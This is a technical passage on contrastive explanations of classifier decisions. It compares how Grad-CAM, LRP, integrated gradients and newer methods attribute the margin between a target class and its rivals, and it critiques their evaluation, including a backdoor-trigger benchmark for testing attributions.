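Shapley values satisfy the same axiom, as Cai (2025) notes in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*. If $v_t(S)$ is the logit of class $t$ when only the features in the set $S$ are present, adding feature $i$ changes the margin by

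$$[v_t(S \cup \{i\}) - v_t(S)] - [v_s(S \cup \{i\}) - v_s(S)].$$

The first bracket is the feature's effect on one logit, and the second is its effect on the other. Averaging their difference over every order of the features gives the feature's Shapley value for the first logit minus its Shapley value for the second. In practice, software estimates these averages from a sample of orders, and using the same sample for both classes avoids adding noise.

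Both attributions must also use the same reference point. Suppose a user explains the billing logit from an empty message and the technical logit from a message that contains "account" twice. "Account" contributes +3.0 to billing and 0 to technical, so subtracting the attributions gives it +3.0 in favour of billing, but its true contribution to the margin is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues sensibly recommend a reference point with a score near zero, but following this advice separately for each class could lead to this mistake, because an input that is neutral for one class may not be neutral for another.

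A shared reference point may not be neutral between the two classes. The differences in contribution add up to $m(\mathbf{x}) - m(\mathbf{x}')$, so their sum equals the input's margin only if the reference point has a margin of zero. If a black image favours A by 1.2 and the input favours A by 0.2, these differences add up to −1.0 and explain why A's lead is smaller for the input than for the black image, even though A still wins.

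### Methods that discard signs

Subtraction fails if a method removes negative values first. Grad-CAM, a popular method for image classifiers, does this in its last step. It starts from the network's final convolutional layer, which produces coarse grids called feature maps. Each map shows where in the image the network detects a certain pattern. Grad-CAM averages the slope of the class's logit over each map, uses that average as the map's weight and adds up the weighted maps. It then applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

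Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) added a ReLU to Grad-CAM to show only the regions that support a class. They thought negative regions probably belonged to other classes. Without the ReLU, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the target object and located it less accurately.

For a comparison, though, the negative values matter. Suppose a region contributes −1.0 to A and −3.0 to B, so it favours A by 2.0. Clipping turns both numbers into zero, which removes the difference. For the stripes in the table, clipping would change 1.0 and −0.5 to 1.0 and 0, reducing the difference from 1.5 to 1.0. $\max(a, 0) - \max(b, 0)$ equals $a - b$ only when neither number is negative or the two are equal.

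Wang and Wang make Grad-CAM linear by leaving out the final ReLU. A user who wants a map without negative values can subtract B's map from A's and then clip the result. Selvaraju and colleagues allow any differentiable output as the target, so Grad-CAM can also explain the margin directly. The clipped map shows only the regions that favour A over B, and reversing the subtraction shows those that favour B.

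The repair is harder for some other methods. Eriksson and colleagues removed the ReLU from XGradCAM, a Grad-CAM variant, and the absolute value from FullGrad. The modified FullGrad produced entirely negative maps, which they had to normalise before any contrast was visible. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) describes a version of Grad-CAM that uses only positive slopes to weight the feature maps. When its developers included the negative slopes, it did worse than ordinary Grad-CAM on 2,510 images. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Deconvnet and guided backpropagation filter out negative signals at the ReLU layers as they work backwards. Subtracting the finished maps can't recover those signals.

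DLBacktrace's default mode is another exception, because it distributes relevance according to the size of each contribution. The next table applies its November 2024 rule to the three image features, with a starting relevance of 1 for each score.

| Feature | A's logit | B's logit | A minus B | Margin explained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body shape | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Stripes | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
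| Background | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.15 | 0.47 |

Subtracting one explanation from the other ranks stripes last, although they tie for first when the rule divides the margin itself. The differences also add up to zero whatever the margin, because both explanations start with the same total.

### Explaining the probability instead

Explaining a softmax probability also includes the other classes, because the probability depends on all the logits. For two classes, the slope of the target's probability is the slope of the margin multiplied by $p_t p_s$. This factor is the same for every feature, so gradient×input ranks body shape, stripes and background in the same order for A's probability as for the margin.

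Cai shows that, with more than two classes, an unclipped Grad-CAM map for a probability is a weighted sum of the differences between the target class's logit map and each other class's logit map. In one example, the logit map for "tiger cat" also highlighted a boxer dog in the same picture, but the probability map did not.

The drawback is that $p_t p_s$ approaches zero when the classifier is confident. In Cai's example, a ResNet-18 classified an image as an axolotl with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The logit map highlighted the animal, but the probability map did not. An attribution of the margin doesn't contain the factor $p_t p_s$, so it doesn't shrink in the same way.

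Lerma and Lucas generally prefer to explain probabilities, because the probability of the correct class captures a feature's whole effect on the training loss, while a single logit does not. They make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM that suffer from vanishing gradients. Integrated gradients is less affected by this problem because it accumulates gradients along a path.

It isn't always obvious whether an explanation describes a classifier's logits or its probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that attribution methods generally don't distinguish clearly between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues, for instance, define integrated gradients for a network with outputs between 0 and 1. But PyTorch classifiers usually end at the logits, and Wang and Wang observe that many people use the method to explain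 the logits instead.

### What a default attribution still answers

In regression, a default attribution is usually the right choice because there is no rival class. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit data. The customer pays the predicted amount, so it makes sense to divide that amount among the features. Default attribution also suits a classifier that gives each label its own sigmoid and can assign several labels at once. Each label's logit determines a separate yes-or-no decision, and adding the same amount to every logit would change the results.

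A default attribution can show what raises a class's score, whether or not the same features raise other scores. This is useful for finding an object in an image. On the ImageNet localisation task with a VGG-16 network, Grad-CAM, with its ReLU, had an error rate of 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for plain gradients. Wang and Wang conclude from their experiments that logit explanations locate objects better, while probability explanations bring out the contrast between classes. In the backdoor benchmark, logits also gave better localisation for gradient methods and for integration methods such as integrated gradients, but Grad-CAM-type methods tended to perform better with probabilities.

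Srinivas and Fleuret offer a reason why logit explanations often look sensible even though the logits contain an arbitrary part. One can read a softmax classifier as an implicit model of the data, in which $e^{z_t(\mathbf{x})}$ is proportional to how likely the input $\mathbf{x}$ is among members of class $t$, if all classes are equally common. The slope of the logit then shows which changes would make the input more typical of its class. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, to make the implicit model fit the real data better. The gradient explanations improved, and they got worse when the fit did. However, one such network was 72.2% accurate, compared with 78.0% for the ordinary one. On this reading, a default attribution may describe what the model treats as typical of A rather than why it chose A over B.

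Finally, default attributions for several classes can reveal features that those classes share. Body shape contributes 5.0 to A and 4.8 to B but only 0.2 to the margin between them, the same as if it had contributed 0.2 and 0. If it contributes just 0.5 to a third class, C, it helps explain why A and B both score higher than C. An engineer checking whether a classifier relies on backgrounds should therefore look at more than one margin. If the background added 3.5 to both A and B, it would contribute nothing to the margin between them, even if it was the main reason both scored higher than C.

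## Which other class should the explanation compare with?

With two classes, there is only one margin to explain. With $n$ classes, the target has $n-1$ rivals, so an explanation has to compare it with one of them or with some combination. Three common choices fit the same formula. If $\phi_i^s$ is the attribution of feature $i$ for the logit of class $s$, the contrast for the target $t$ is

$$\phi_i^t - \sum_{s \neq t} q_s\,\phi_i^s, \qquad \sum_{s \neq t} q_s = 1.$$

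The weight $q_s$ determines how much rival $s$ counts. Because the weights add up to 1, anything that raises all the logits equally cancels out, as it does in a margin.

### Mean, max and weighted contrast

Mean contrast gives every rival the same weight, $1/(n-1)$. Max contrast gives all the weight to the rival with the highest logit. Wang and Wang propose a weighted contrast, which applies softmax to the rivals alone:

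$$q_s = \frac{e^{z_s}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{z_k}}.$$

A rival class's weight is its share of the probability that the classifier doesn't assign to the target class. If a rival's logit is 3 below the strongest rival's, its weight is about a twentieth as large.

Suppose the animal classifier has a third class, C, and body shape, stripes and background each contribute 1.0 to C's logit. The classifier gives A a probability of 55%, B 45% and C 0.4%.

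| Feature | Default (A's logit) | Mean contrast | Max contrast | Weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body shape | 5.0 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| Stripes | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.49 |
| Background | 2.0 | −0.25 | −1.5 | −1.48 |
| Total | 8.0 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.24 |

Mean contrast again ranks body shape first, because it weights C as heavily as B even though the classifier assigns C almost no probability. Weighted contrast gives nearly the same result as max contrast, because B carries 99% of the weight.

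Mean contrast becomes less useful as the number of classes grows. Wang and Wang tried it on a classifier of 200 bird species, where each rival has a weight of only 1/199 and the rivals' positive and negative values partly cancel. The maps were almost the same as the default Grad-CAM maps, and Eriksson and colleagues found the same in their reproduction. They describe mean contrast as an average, but their printed formula omits the division by $n-1$. As printed, the formula subtracts the sum over all the rivals, so the arbitrary part of the logits does not cancel.

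Max contrast compares each class only with the most likely other class, so its maps for the two most likely classes are exact opposites. In one of Wang and Wang's bird pictures, the head supported both the most likely species, the groove-billed ani, and the third most likely, the shiny cowbird. The weighted map showed that the head supported the cowbird more. The max map for the ani couldn't show this, because the cowbird wasn't part of the comparison.

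Max contrast can also change abruptly. Suppose C's contributions were 1.0, 4.0 and 2.8, so that its logit equalled B's. A tiny change in the image could then switch the comparison from B to C, and the contrast would jump from 0.2, 1.5 and −1.5 to 4.0, −3.0 and −0.8. Weighted contrast would stay close to the average of the two, which is 2.1, −0.75 and −1.15. But the −0.75 for stripes describes neither comparison, because stripes favour A over B by 1.5 and C over A by 3.0. When two rivals are this close, it is better to report the two margins separately.

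Wang and Wang credit max contrast to Dhurandhar and colleagues, whose own method doesn't subtract attributions. Abhishek and Kamath (2022), in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*, describe that method as a search for a minimal set of features whose presence is enough for the prediction and a set whose absence is necessary for it.

### The slope of the probability

Weighted contrast has a useful connection to the target's probability. Lerma and Lucas work out how the probability responds to each logit:

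$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial z_t} = p_t(1-p_t), \qquad \frac{\partial p_t}{\partial z_s} = -p_t p_s \quad (s \neq t).$$

The chain rule then gives the gradient of the probability with respect to the input:

$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\nabla z_t - \sum_{s \neq t} p_t p_s \nabla z_s = p_t(1-p_t)\left[\nabla z_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \frac{p_s}{1-p_t}\nabla z_s\right].$$

The fraction $p_s/(1-p_t)$ is the weight $q_s$, so the bracket is the weighted contrast of the logit gradients. A single backward pass from the target's probability therefore gives the weighted contrast, up to a positive factor, without explaining each class separately. Wang and Wang show that the same holds for gradient×input and for Grad-CAM without its final ReLU, and Eriksson and colleagues extend the proof to their modified XGradCAM.

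The factor $p_t(1-p_t)$ affects the size of the attributions but not their direction. It peaks at 0.25 when the target's probability is 50%, as happens when two classes tie and the others have negligible probability. At 99% it is about 0.01.

Suppose an engineer adds a bias of 10 to A's logit. The weighted contrast stays at 0.23, 1.49 and −1.48, because its weights depend only on the rivals. But A's probability rises to 99.996%, and the factor falls from 0.25 to 0.00004. The gradient×input attribution of stripes for A's probability therefore falls from 0.37 to 0.00006, although the features keep the same ranking. Users can compare features within one image, but they shouldn't compare raw sizes between images.

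In theory the direction survives however confident the classifier is, but rounding can destroy it in practice once the computer stores the probability as exactly 1. The log-odds of the target avoid the problem:

$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = z_t - \log\sum_{s \neq t} e^{z_s}.$$

Their gradient is exactly the weighted contrast, with no extra factor.

Lerma and Lucas also suggest the logarithm of the probability as an alternative. Its gradient is $(1-p_t)$ times the weighted contrast, so it too has the same direction. This explains why, in their example, Grad-CAM maps for the probability and its logarithm looked almost identical. The maps differed for RSI Grad-CAM, a variant that accumulates gradients over a sequence of inputs.

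### Integrated gradients

With integrated gradients, the factor and the rivals' weights both change along the path. For the target's probability, the method gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(p_t) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 p_t(1-p_t)\left[\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{s \neq t} q_s\frac{\partial z_s}{\partial x_i}\right]d\alpha,$$

where everything inside the integral takes its value at the point $\mathbf{x}' + \alpha(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}')$.

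In the animal example, suppose the classifier is linear, without biases, and the reference point is zero. At the start of the path all three logits are zero, so B and C have equal weights, as in mean contrast. By the end, B has 99% of the weight. Integrating along the path gives attributions of 0.18 for body shape, 0.32 for stripes and −0.28 for background. Overall, C has 14% of the weight, compared with less than 1% in the weighted contrast, and the attribution for body shape is 57% as large as that for stripes, up from 16%.

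Wang and Wang argue that integrated gradients with a zero reference point equals gradient×input for ReLU networks without biases. This holds for the logits, which double when the input doubles, but not for the probabilities, so the equivalence with weighted contrast fails even in this simple example.

Integrated gradients of the probability are still a reasonable way to explain what raised A's probability from 33% at the reference point to 55%. To get the weighted contrast instead, a user can fix the weights at their values for the actual input and apply integrated gradients to $z_t - \sum_{s \neq t} q_s z_s$. Because the method is linear, this returns 0.23, 1.49 and −1.48.

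### Contrast within relevance propagation

Gu, Yang and Tresp developed contrastive layer-wise relevance propagation (CLRP) in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*. It has three steps:

1. Apply LRP to the target's logit.
2. Apply LRP again from a "virtual" class that stands for the opposite of the target, with the same starting total.
3. Subtract the second map from the first and set negative values to zero.

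Since LRP conserves relevance, the two maps have equal totals and don't need rescaling before the subtraction.

Gu and colleagues offer two ways to build the virtual class. One divides the target's score evenly among all the other classes. The other keeps the target but reverses the signs of its last-layer weights. Because their propagation rule propagates only positive contributions, the reversed weights send relevance to units that lowered the target's logit. This second version involves no other class, so it is closer to separating evidence for the target from evidence against it than to explaining the margin between the target and another class.

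The even division has the same weakness as mean contrast. Suppose the three animal features are units just before the output. A's score of 8.0 gives them 5.0, 1.0 and 2.0. CLRP then divides another 8.0 equally between B and C, which pass back 3.65, 1.33 and 3.02 in total. After subtraction and clipping, only body shape remains, with 1.35. Stripes get nothing, although they are the main reason that A beat B. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their maps for similar classes remain similar. This is expected with 1,000 classes, because the virtual opposites of two similar classes have 998 classes in common.

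*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019) replaces the even division with the slopes of the softmax. The target starts with a relevance of $p_t(1-p_t)$ and each rival with $-p_t p_s$. These values add up to zero, as in CLRP, but the most likely rivals get the largest penalties. The method propagates all the values to the input, where it sets negative values to zero. In the animal example, it ranks stripes first at 0.030, followed by body shape at 0.012 and background at zero.

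In one picture of a spider's web, the method removed almost all of the spider from the map for "spider web". It did poorly when the target filled the whole image or was only a minor part of it. With "chocolate sauce", for instance, the penalties for other objects overwhelmed the target.

Wang and Wang object that Iwana and colleagues don't sufficiently justify using the softmax slope only as a starting value. This matters because LRP divides each starting value into shares. In the animal example, the method therefore compares body shape's 63% share of A's relevance with its 58% share of B's, rather than the contributions themselves, 5.0 and 4.8. With basic LRP, a user could fix this by starting the target at $z_t$ and each rival at $-q_s z_s$, which gives the weighted contrast of the LRP attributions.

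### Projecting the representation

Jacovi and colleagues apply the contrast to the network's internal representation, $\mathbf{h}$, before attributing anything to the input. They project it onto the direction $\mathbf{u}$, the target's last-layer weights minus the contrast class's:

$$C(\mathbf{h}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\mathbf{u}^T}{\mathbf{u}^T\mathbf{u}}\mathbf{h}.$$

In the help-desk classifier, we can treat the word counts as $\mathbf{h}$. For "invoice", "error" and "account", the counts are 1, 1 and 2, and the entries of $\mathbf{u}$ are 3, −2.5 and 0. The projection changes the counts to 0.10, −0.08 and 0, which removes "account". The billing and technical logits fall from 4.0 and 3.5 to 0.28 and −0.22, but the margin is still 0.5. The projection preserves only the difference between the logits, although Jacovi and colleagues state in a footnote that discarding the other directions leaves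 both logits unaffected.

To score a word or phrase, they mask it, run the model again and measure the change in the target's probability relative to the contrast class:

$$\delta = \frac{p_t}{p_t + p_s} - \frac{p'_t}{p'_t + p'_s},$$

where $p'$ is a probability after masking. Each fraction is the sigmoid of a margin. Since the projection preserves the margin, it doesn't change $\delta$, and a user can calculate the score directly from the two logits. Masking "invoice" lowers billing's share from 62% to 8%, so $\delta$ is 0.55. Masking "error" raises it to 95%, so $\delta$ is −0.33. Masking "account" has no effect.

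### Using the training loss

In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) explain why a network chose class P rather than class Q by calculating the cross-entropy training loss as if Q were the correct label. They then use the gradient of that loss in Grad-CAM, in place of the gradient of P's logit. A positive value marks evidence against Q.

The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the class's probability, minus 1 for Q, so the gradient is

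$$\nabla J_Q = \sum_k p_k\nabla z_k - \nabla z_Q = \sum_{k \neq Q} p_k(\nabla z_k - \nabla z_Q).$$

This compares Q with every other class, weighted by probability. If P has nearly all the probability, the result is close to the margin between P and Q. Otherwise it is better described as an answer to "Why not Q?"

The animal example shows the difference when C is the contrast class. The margin between A and C gives the three features 4.0, 0 and 1.0, whereas the loss gradient multiplied by the inputs gives 3.90, −0.67 and 1.67. Stripes contribute equally to A and C, so they can't explain why the classifier chose A rather than C. The loss gradient method still gives them −0.67 because B has 45% of the probability and stripes favour C over B.

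If a user sets Q to the predicted class, the gradient points opposite to that class's weighted contrast. The resulting map highlights whatever keeps the classifier from being more confident. For a picture of a dog and a cat that the network classified as a bull mastiff, the map highlighted the cat.

Prabhushankar and colleagues also apply the method to a network that rates image quality, using the squared error as the loss. They ask, for example, why a picture of a lighthouse scored 0.58 rather than 0.75 or 1. For a single score P and an alternative score Q, the gradient of the squared error is $2(P-Q)$ times the gradient of P, so changing Q can only rescale the map or reverse its signs. Yet their map for 1 highlighted parts of the cliff and sky that the map for 0.75 did not. The network rates the image in patches, which could explain the difference if $P-Q$ varied from patch to patch.

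### When the user chooses the contrast class

A user may already have an alternative in mind, but some alternatives are uninformative. Prabhushankar and colleagues calculated maps comparing "bull mastiff" with each of the other 999 ImageNet classes. Most of the maps were similar, highlighting the dog's face whether the alternative was a golf ball or a minibus. The map comparing "bull mastiff" with "boxer", a similar breed, highlighted the snout.

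The golf-ball map is correct, since the face is evidence that the picture is not of a golf ball, but hardly anyone would have wondered about that. When nothing in the image supports the contrast class, there is little to subtract, and the result resembles the default attribution. The margin between A and C, for instance, ranks the features in the same order as A's logit does. Wang and Wang similarly argue that people may want to know why a classifier chose apple pie rather than bread pudding, but not why it didn't choose Greek salad. They compare the top two classes only on images where the second class has a probability above 10%.

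A class with a low probability can still be a good contrast class. If a classifier makes a confident mistake, the correct label is the natural comparison, even though its probability may be very low. Jacovi and colleagues use this comparison to debug a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. They take the model's wrong answer as the target and the correct answer as the contrast class, then look for the words that best explain the difference. They also warn that readers may assume a different contrast class from the one behind the explanation, which is a good reason to state which one was used.

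We can also start with a feature and look for the contrast classes for which it matters most. Jacovi and colleagues masked names and pronouns in biographies to see how much a model relied on them to predict professions. For people the model classified as paralegals, masking lowered the probability of "paralegal" relative to "attorney" by an average of 10.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points relative to "accountant" and 0.02 relative to "composer". In the dataset, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys are men, so the model was probably using gender to tell the two professions apart.

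This ranking favours contrast classes that were already close to the target. If masking lowers the margin from 0.5 to −0.5, the relative probability falls by 24 percentage points. If it lowers the margin from 8 to 7, the probability falls by only 0.06 points, although the words contributed just as much. Ranking contrast classes by the change in the margin would avoid this.

Users can also compare the target with a group of classes, such as all the other dog breeds, by restricting the weighted contrast to that group. The choice of contrast can reverse the sign of a feature's attribution. For example, the background's attribution for A is −1.5 when the contrast class is B, but +1.0 when it is C.

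## Does comparing classes improve explanations of image classifiers?

Wang and Wang illustrate weighted contrast with a photograph of a seabird. Their classifier gave northern fulmar a probability of 0.731 and black-footed albatross 0.221. Grad-CAM, without its final ReLU, highlighted the bird for both species. Wang and Wang then blurred the pixels that each map marked as evidence against its species. If the map is right, blurring those pixels should raise the classifier's probability for that species, or at least not lower it much.

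| Pixels blurred | Albatross | Fulmar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.221 | 0.731 |
| Against albatross, according to Grad-CAM | 0.013 | 0.953 |
| Against albatross, according to weighted contrast | 0.835 | 0.002 |
| Against fulmar, according to Grad-CAM | 0.041 | 0.952 |
| Against fulmar, according to weighted contrast | 0.002 | 0.962 |

When the image was blurred using Grad-CAM's explanation for the albatross, the predicted probability of albatross fell to nearly zero. Most of the bird was left unblurred, and its features supported both species but supported the fulmar more. When weighted contrast guided the blurring instead, the classifier switched its prediction to the albatross. The two methods did about equally well for the fulmar, which the classifier already favored.

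### Keeping only the supporting pixels

Wang and Wang ran a larger version of this test on five datasets of similar-looking classes: birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars. They kept only the pixels with positive attribution values for a class, or only those with negative values, and replaced the rest with a blur, zeros or the average colour. They then measured each of the two most likely classes' share of their combined probability. They left out every image whose second class had a probability of 0.1 or less, so the results apply only to images with a plausible second class.

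The second class showed the largest differences. With Grad-CAM and blurring, its relative probability started at 0.28–0.31, depending on the dataset. Keeping its positive pixels raised this to 0.41–0.67 with default maps and 0.78–0.89 with weighted contrast.

Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test on the bird dataset CUB-200 with their own code and the same threshold of 0.1. They made both methods alter the same number of pixels so that neither gained an advantage by marking a larger area. These are their results for Grad-CAM with blurring.

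| Relative probability | Original image | Default | Weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class, keeping its positive pixels | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| First class, keeping its negative pixels | 0.712 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second class, keeping its positive pixels | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Second class, keeping its negative pixels | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The default method fails in the last row. It identifies those pixels as evidence against the second class, but keeping only them made that class more likely relative to the first.

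This may happen because removing any evidence tends to bring two competing classes closer to 0.5 each. The default method's rise from 0.288 to 0.461 could have the same cause, and if so, it doesn't show that the map highlighted evidence for the second class. Weighted contrast took the second class well past 0.5 in one direction and further below it in the other, which a general loss of evidence can't easily explain. Testing a random mask of the same size would settle which explanation is right, but neither team's published tables include one.

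The result hardly depended on how Eriksson and colleagues filled the missing areas. Weighted contrast raised the second class to 0.761 when they used zeros instead of blurring, and to 0.759 when they used the average colour. XGradCAM gave slightly higher figures, between 0.777 and 0.785.

They also ran the test on images whose second class had a probability below 0.1. The first class started at a relative probability of 0.985. Keeping its positive pixels gave 0.981 with the default map and 0.979 with weighted contrast, and keeping its negative pixels gave 0.442 and 0.351. The positive-pixel results are not very informative, because 0.985 has almost no room to rise. But Eriksson and colleagues also saw no visible difference between the two maps when the second class had a probability near zero. They suggest that when no other class stands out, the other classes' attributions largely cancel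 one another. They also found that attributions grow with the logit, so a dominant class's attribution can be three or four times as strong as the others.

### What the reproduction could not match

Eriksson and colleagues confirmed the main numerical patterns but ran into several errors and omissions in the original paper:

- The paper gives a limit of 0.001 on how far each pixel could move in one experiment, but Wang and Wang told them that the real limit was 0.003.
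- The equation for enforcing that limit has its minimum and maximum the wrong way round. As printed, it would let some pixels stray slightly outside the valid range of colours.
- The network was a version of VGG-16 with batch normalisation, which the paper doesn't mention.
- The seabird photograph has the wrong species label. This doesn't undermine the blurring result, which concerns the classifier's own probabilities.

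The heatmaps were harder to reproduce. Wang and Wang report that default maps have much larger positive areas than negative ones, but Eriksson and colleagues found the opposite in every Grad-CAM example they displayed. Eriksson's team suspects that the two groups drew their maps differently, but Wang and Wang don't describe their procedure in enough detail to check. The size of the positive and negative areas may therefore not be a reliable way to judge either method.

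The reproduction also extended the comparison to a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and can combine information from distant patches at any layer. Most of the Grad-CAM maps, with or without contrast, had no apparent relation to the image. Attention rollout, which traces information back through the network's attention weights, worked better. For a picture of pad thai and rice, it highlighted the noodles for one class and the rice for the other, and adding contrast made the maps more detailed. But these examples were hand-picked, and the team didn't run the blurring test on the transformer.

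### Does the test favour the method?

Eriksson and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Weighted contrast is equivalent to explaining the target's probability, and all of Wang and Wang's experiments judge explanations by probability, so one would expect a method derived from the probability to beat one derived from the logit.

The objection is strongest against Wang and Wang's experiment on 50,000 ImageNet images and nine networks. They changed every pixel slightly, up or down according to the sign of its attribution. Weighted and max contrast raised the target's probability and the classifier's accuracy, while the default method and mean contrast mainly raised the logit. This is further evidence that mean contrast barely differs from the default when there are many classes. Eriksson and colleagues found the same pattern.

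But for small steps the mathematics guarantees the main result. If each pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in a direction $d_i$, which is either +1 or −1, the target's probability changes by approximately

$$\Delta p_t \approx \epsilon\sum_i d_i\,\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x_i}.$$

The sum is largest when every $d_i$ has the same sign as the slope it multiplies. The weighted contrast of the gradients always has those signs, so no other method can raise the probability more. For the same reason, no method can raise the logit more than the default gradient does.

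The blurring test is less circular because blurring half an image is a large change, and a slope calculated at the original image may not predict its effect. The result is evidence that weighted contrast finds regions that control the choice between two leading classes. It is weaker evidence that the default maps are bad explanations, because those maps aren't meant to explain that choice.

Wang and Wang also didn't compare their method with earlier contrastive ones. Eriksson and colleagues accept this because many of those methods are designed to find ways to change the prediction, which is a different task. But CLRP, like Wang and Wang's method, is meant to isolate what separates the target from other classes, so it would have been a suitable comparison.

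An independent test would need images in which the experimenter already knows which features separate the classes. The score could then measure whether the explanation identifies those features, without using the classifier's probabilities. The images should also contain features that support both classes, since a contrastive explanation is supposed to leave those out.

### Planting the cause

One way to test explanations is to train a classifier so that the cause of its predictions is known in advance. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) added a pattern, called a trigger, to training images and labelled those images with a class they had chosen. The networks learned to predict that class whenever the trigger was present, so a good explanation of such a prediction should highlight the trigger.

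Each attribution method was scored on two measures. The first was how often the classifier still predicted the planted class after the method's highest-ranked pixels were replaced with pixels from the clean image. The second, trigger recall, was how much of the trigger the highest-ranked pixels covered. Trigger recall depends on the trigger's known position, so it avoids the circularity of relying on the classifier's output.

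Yang and colleagues compared Wang and Wang's contrastive output with the standard output that had worked best for each family of methods. They found that contrast had no general advantage. Integrated gradients and similar methods performed about as well with either output, while simple gradient methods did worse with contrast. The findings for Grad-CAM-type methods are unclear, because Yang and colleagues report in their discussion that contrast did not match the standard output for any of these methods except FullGrad, but in their summary they include this family among those where contrast was competitive.

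The Grad-CAM comparison is odd because the standard output for Grad-CAM methods was already the probability, which should rank the pixels exactly as weighted contrast does, apart from rounding errors. A real gap in the results would suggest that the two settings differed in some other way.

This benchmark also has little of the shared evidence that contrastive methods were designed to remove, because the trigger supports one class and the rest of the picture mostly supports another. A better test could plant two patterns, one that raises the logits of both classes A and B and one that raises only A's. A default attribution for A should highlight both patterns, while an explanation of A rather than B should highlight only the second. Yang and colleagues left out LRP on the grounds that it violates basic axioms, so their results don't show how contrast affects relevance propagation.

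### Look-alike classes

Recent work has focused on classes that share most of their features. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025), which develops counterfactual explanations for misclassified images, observes that ordinary attribution maps work poorly for such classes. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two blue birds, the blue grosbeak and the grandala. Grad-CAM highlighted the body for both, although the two species differ mainly in wing colour.

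Finer-CAM changes what Grad-CAM explains. In place of the target's logit it uses

$$z_t - \gamma z_s,$$

where $s$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives ordinary Grad-CAM, and setting it to 1 gives the margin. Zhang and colleagues use 0.6 by default and average the result over three similar classes.

At that setting, much of the shared evidence remains. For the two similar animals from earlier, $\gamma = 0.6$ gives body shape 2.12, stripes 1.3 and background −0.1, so body shape still ranks first. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the values are 1.16, 1.4 and −0.8, so stripes rank first. A strength below 1 also does not fully cancel arbitrary terms that the logits share.

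To evaluate the maps, Zhang and colleagues masked the 5% of pixels with the highest values and measured the relative drop, which is the fall in the target's probability minus the fall in the most similar class's probability. Across three datasets and three versions of the method, Finer-CAM increased the relative drop by 4% to 11%. On a dataset of 525 bird species, for example, it rose from 0.174 to 0.192 with Grad-CAM. Zhang and colleagues call the drops "much higher" in their conclusion, which overstates gains of this size. A standard deletion test, which tracks only the target's probability as more pixels are removed, showed almost no difference.

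Circularity is a problem here too. When Zhang and colleagues compared the target with only one other class, the relative drop depended heavily on which class they chose:

| Comparison class | Relative drop |
|---|---|
| None (Grad-CAM) | 0.174 |
| Second most likely | 0.198 |
| Third most likely | 0.178 |
| Fourth most likely | 0.174 |
| Average over similar classes | 0.192 |

They acknowledge that comparing with the second most likely class directly optimises the measure. Comparing with the fourth gave no improvement at all.

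The localisation test is more independent, since it uses boxes that people drew around the objects. It measures the share of a map's total value that falls inside the box. On CUB-200, Finer-CAM raised this share from 0.582 to 0.629 with Grad-CAM and from 0.625 to 0.682 with Layer-CAM, a related method. On a dataset of cars, the gains were about 0.01 or less. Similar birds often appear against similar backgrounds, so subtracting one class from another can remove background that the default map includes. But the box surrounds the whole bird, so a map that highlighted the body instead of the wings would score just as well. The test therefore doesn't establish that Finer-CAM found the features that distinguish the species.

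Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested whether attribution maps for different classes differ. For each image, they compared the top 5% of pixels for the two most likely classes, and a method passed if the typical overlap was below 50%. Grad-CAM passed on DenseNet but failed on ConvNeXt, ResNet and VGG. It also failed on DenseNet when they switched from the last convolutional layer to the normalisation layer after it.

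Their own method, CASE, passed on all four networks. It finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target and averages the gradients of their logits. It then removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as that average. This projection differs from a margin. If the three animal features each have a value of 1 and B is the only comparison class, CASE gives body shape 0.88, stripes 1.43 and background −1.00, while the margin gives 0.2, 1.5 and −1.5.

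Low overlap is a weak standard on its own. Two random maps would overlap by only about 5% and pass easily, and two species may really differ in the same place, such as the beak. For this reason, Williamson and colleagues also masked each map's top pixels and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. On DenseNet and ResNet, CASE did no better or worse than the five other methods. On ConvNeXt it beat two of them, and on VGG it lost to LayerCAM and ScoreCAM. (The paper names Grad-CAM++ as a third method that did better on VGG, but its own table has Grad-CAM++ at 0.102 and CASE at 0.132.)

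CASE produced more distinct maps without a consistent gain or loss on the usual measure. Williamson and colleagues explain that the most distinctive region isn't always the one whose removal lowers confidence most. If body shape strongly supports both class A and class B, hiding it can sharply reduce confidence in A even though body shape hardly helps to distinguish A from B.

### Comparing concepts instead of pixels

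Heatmaps show where a difference lies but not what it is. A highlighted wing might matter for its colour, shape or texture. Visser and colleagues try to address this by attributing the margin to visual concepts. They extract ten concepts for each target class from a late layer of a ResNet-50 network. People can then judge what a concept represents by looking at image crops in which it is strong.

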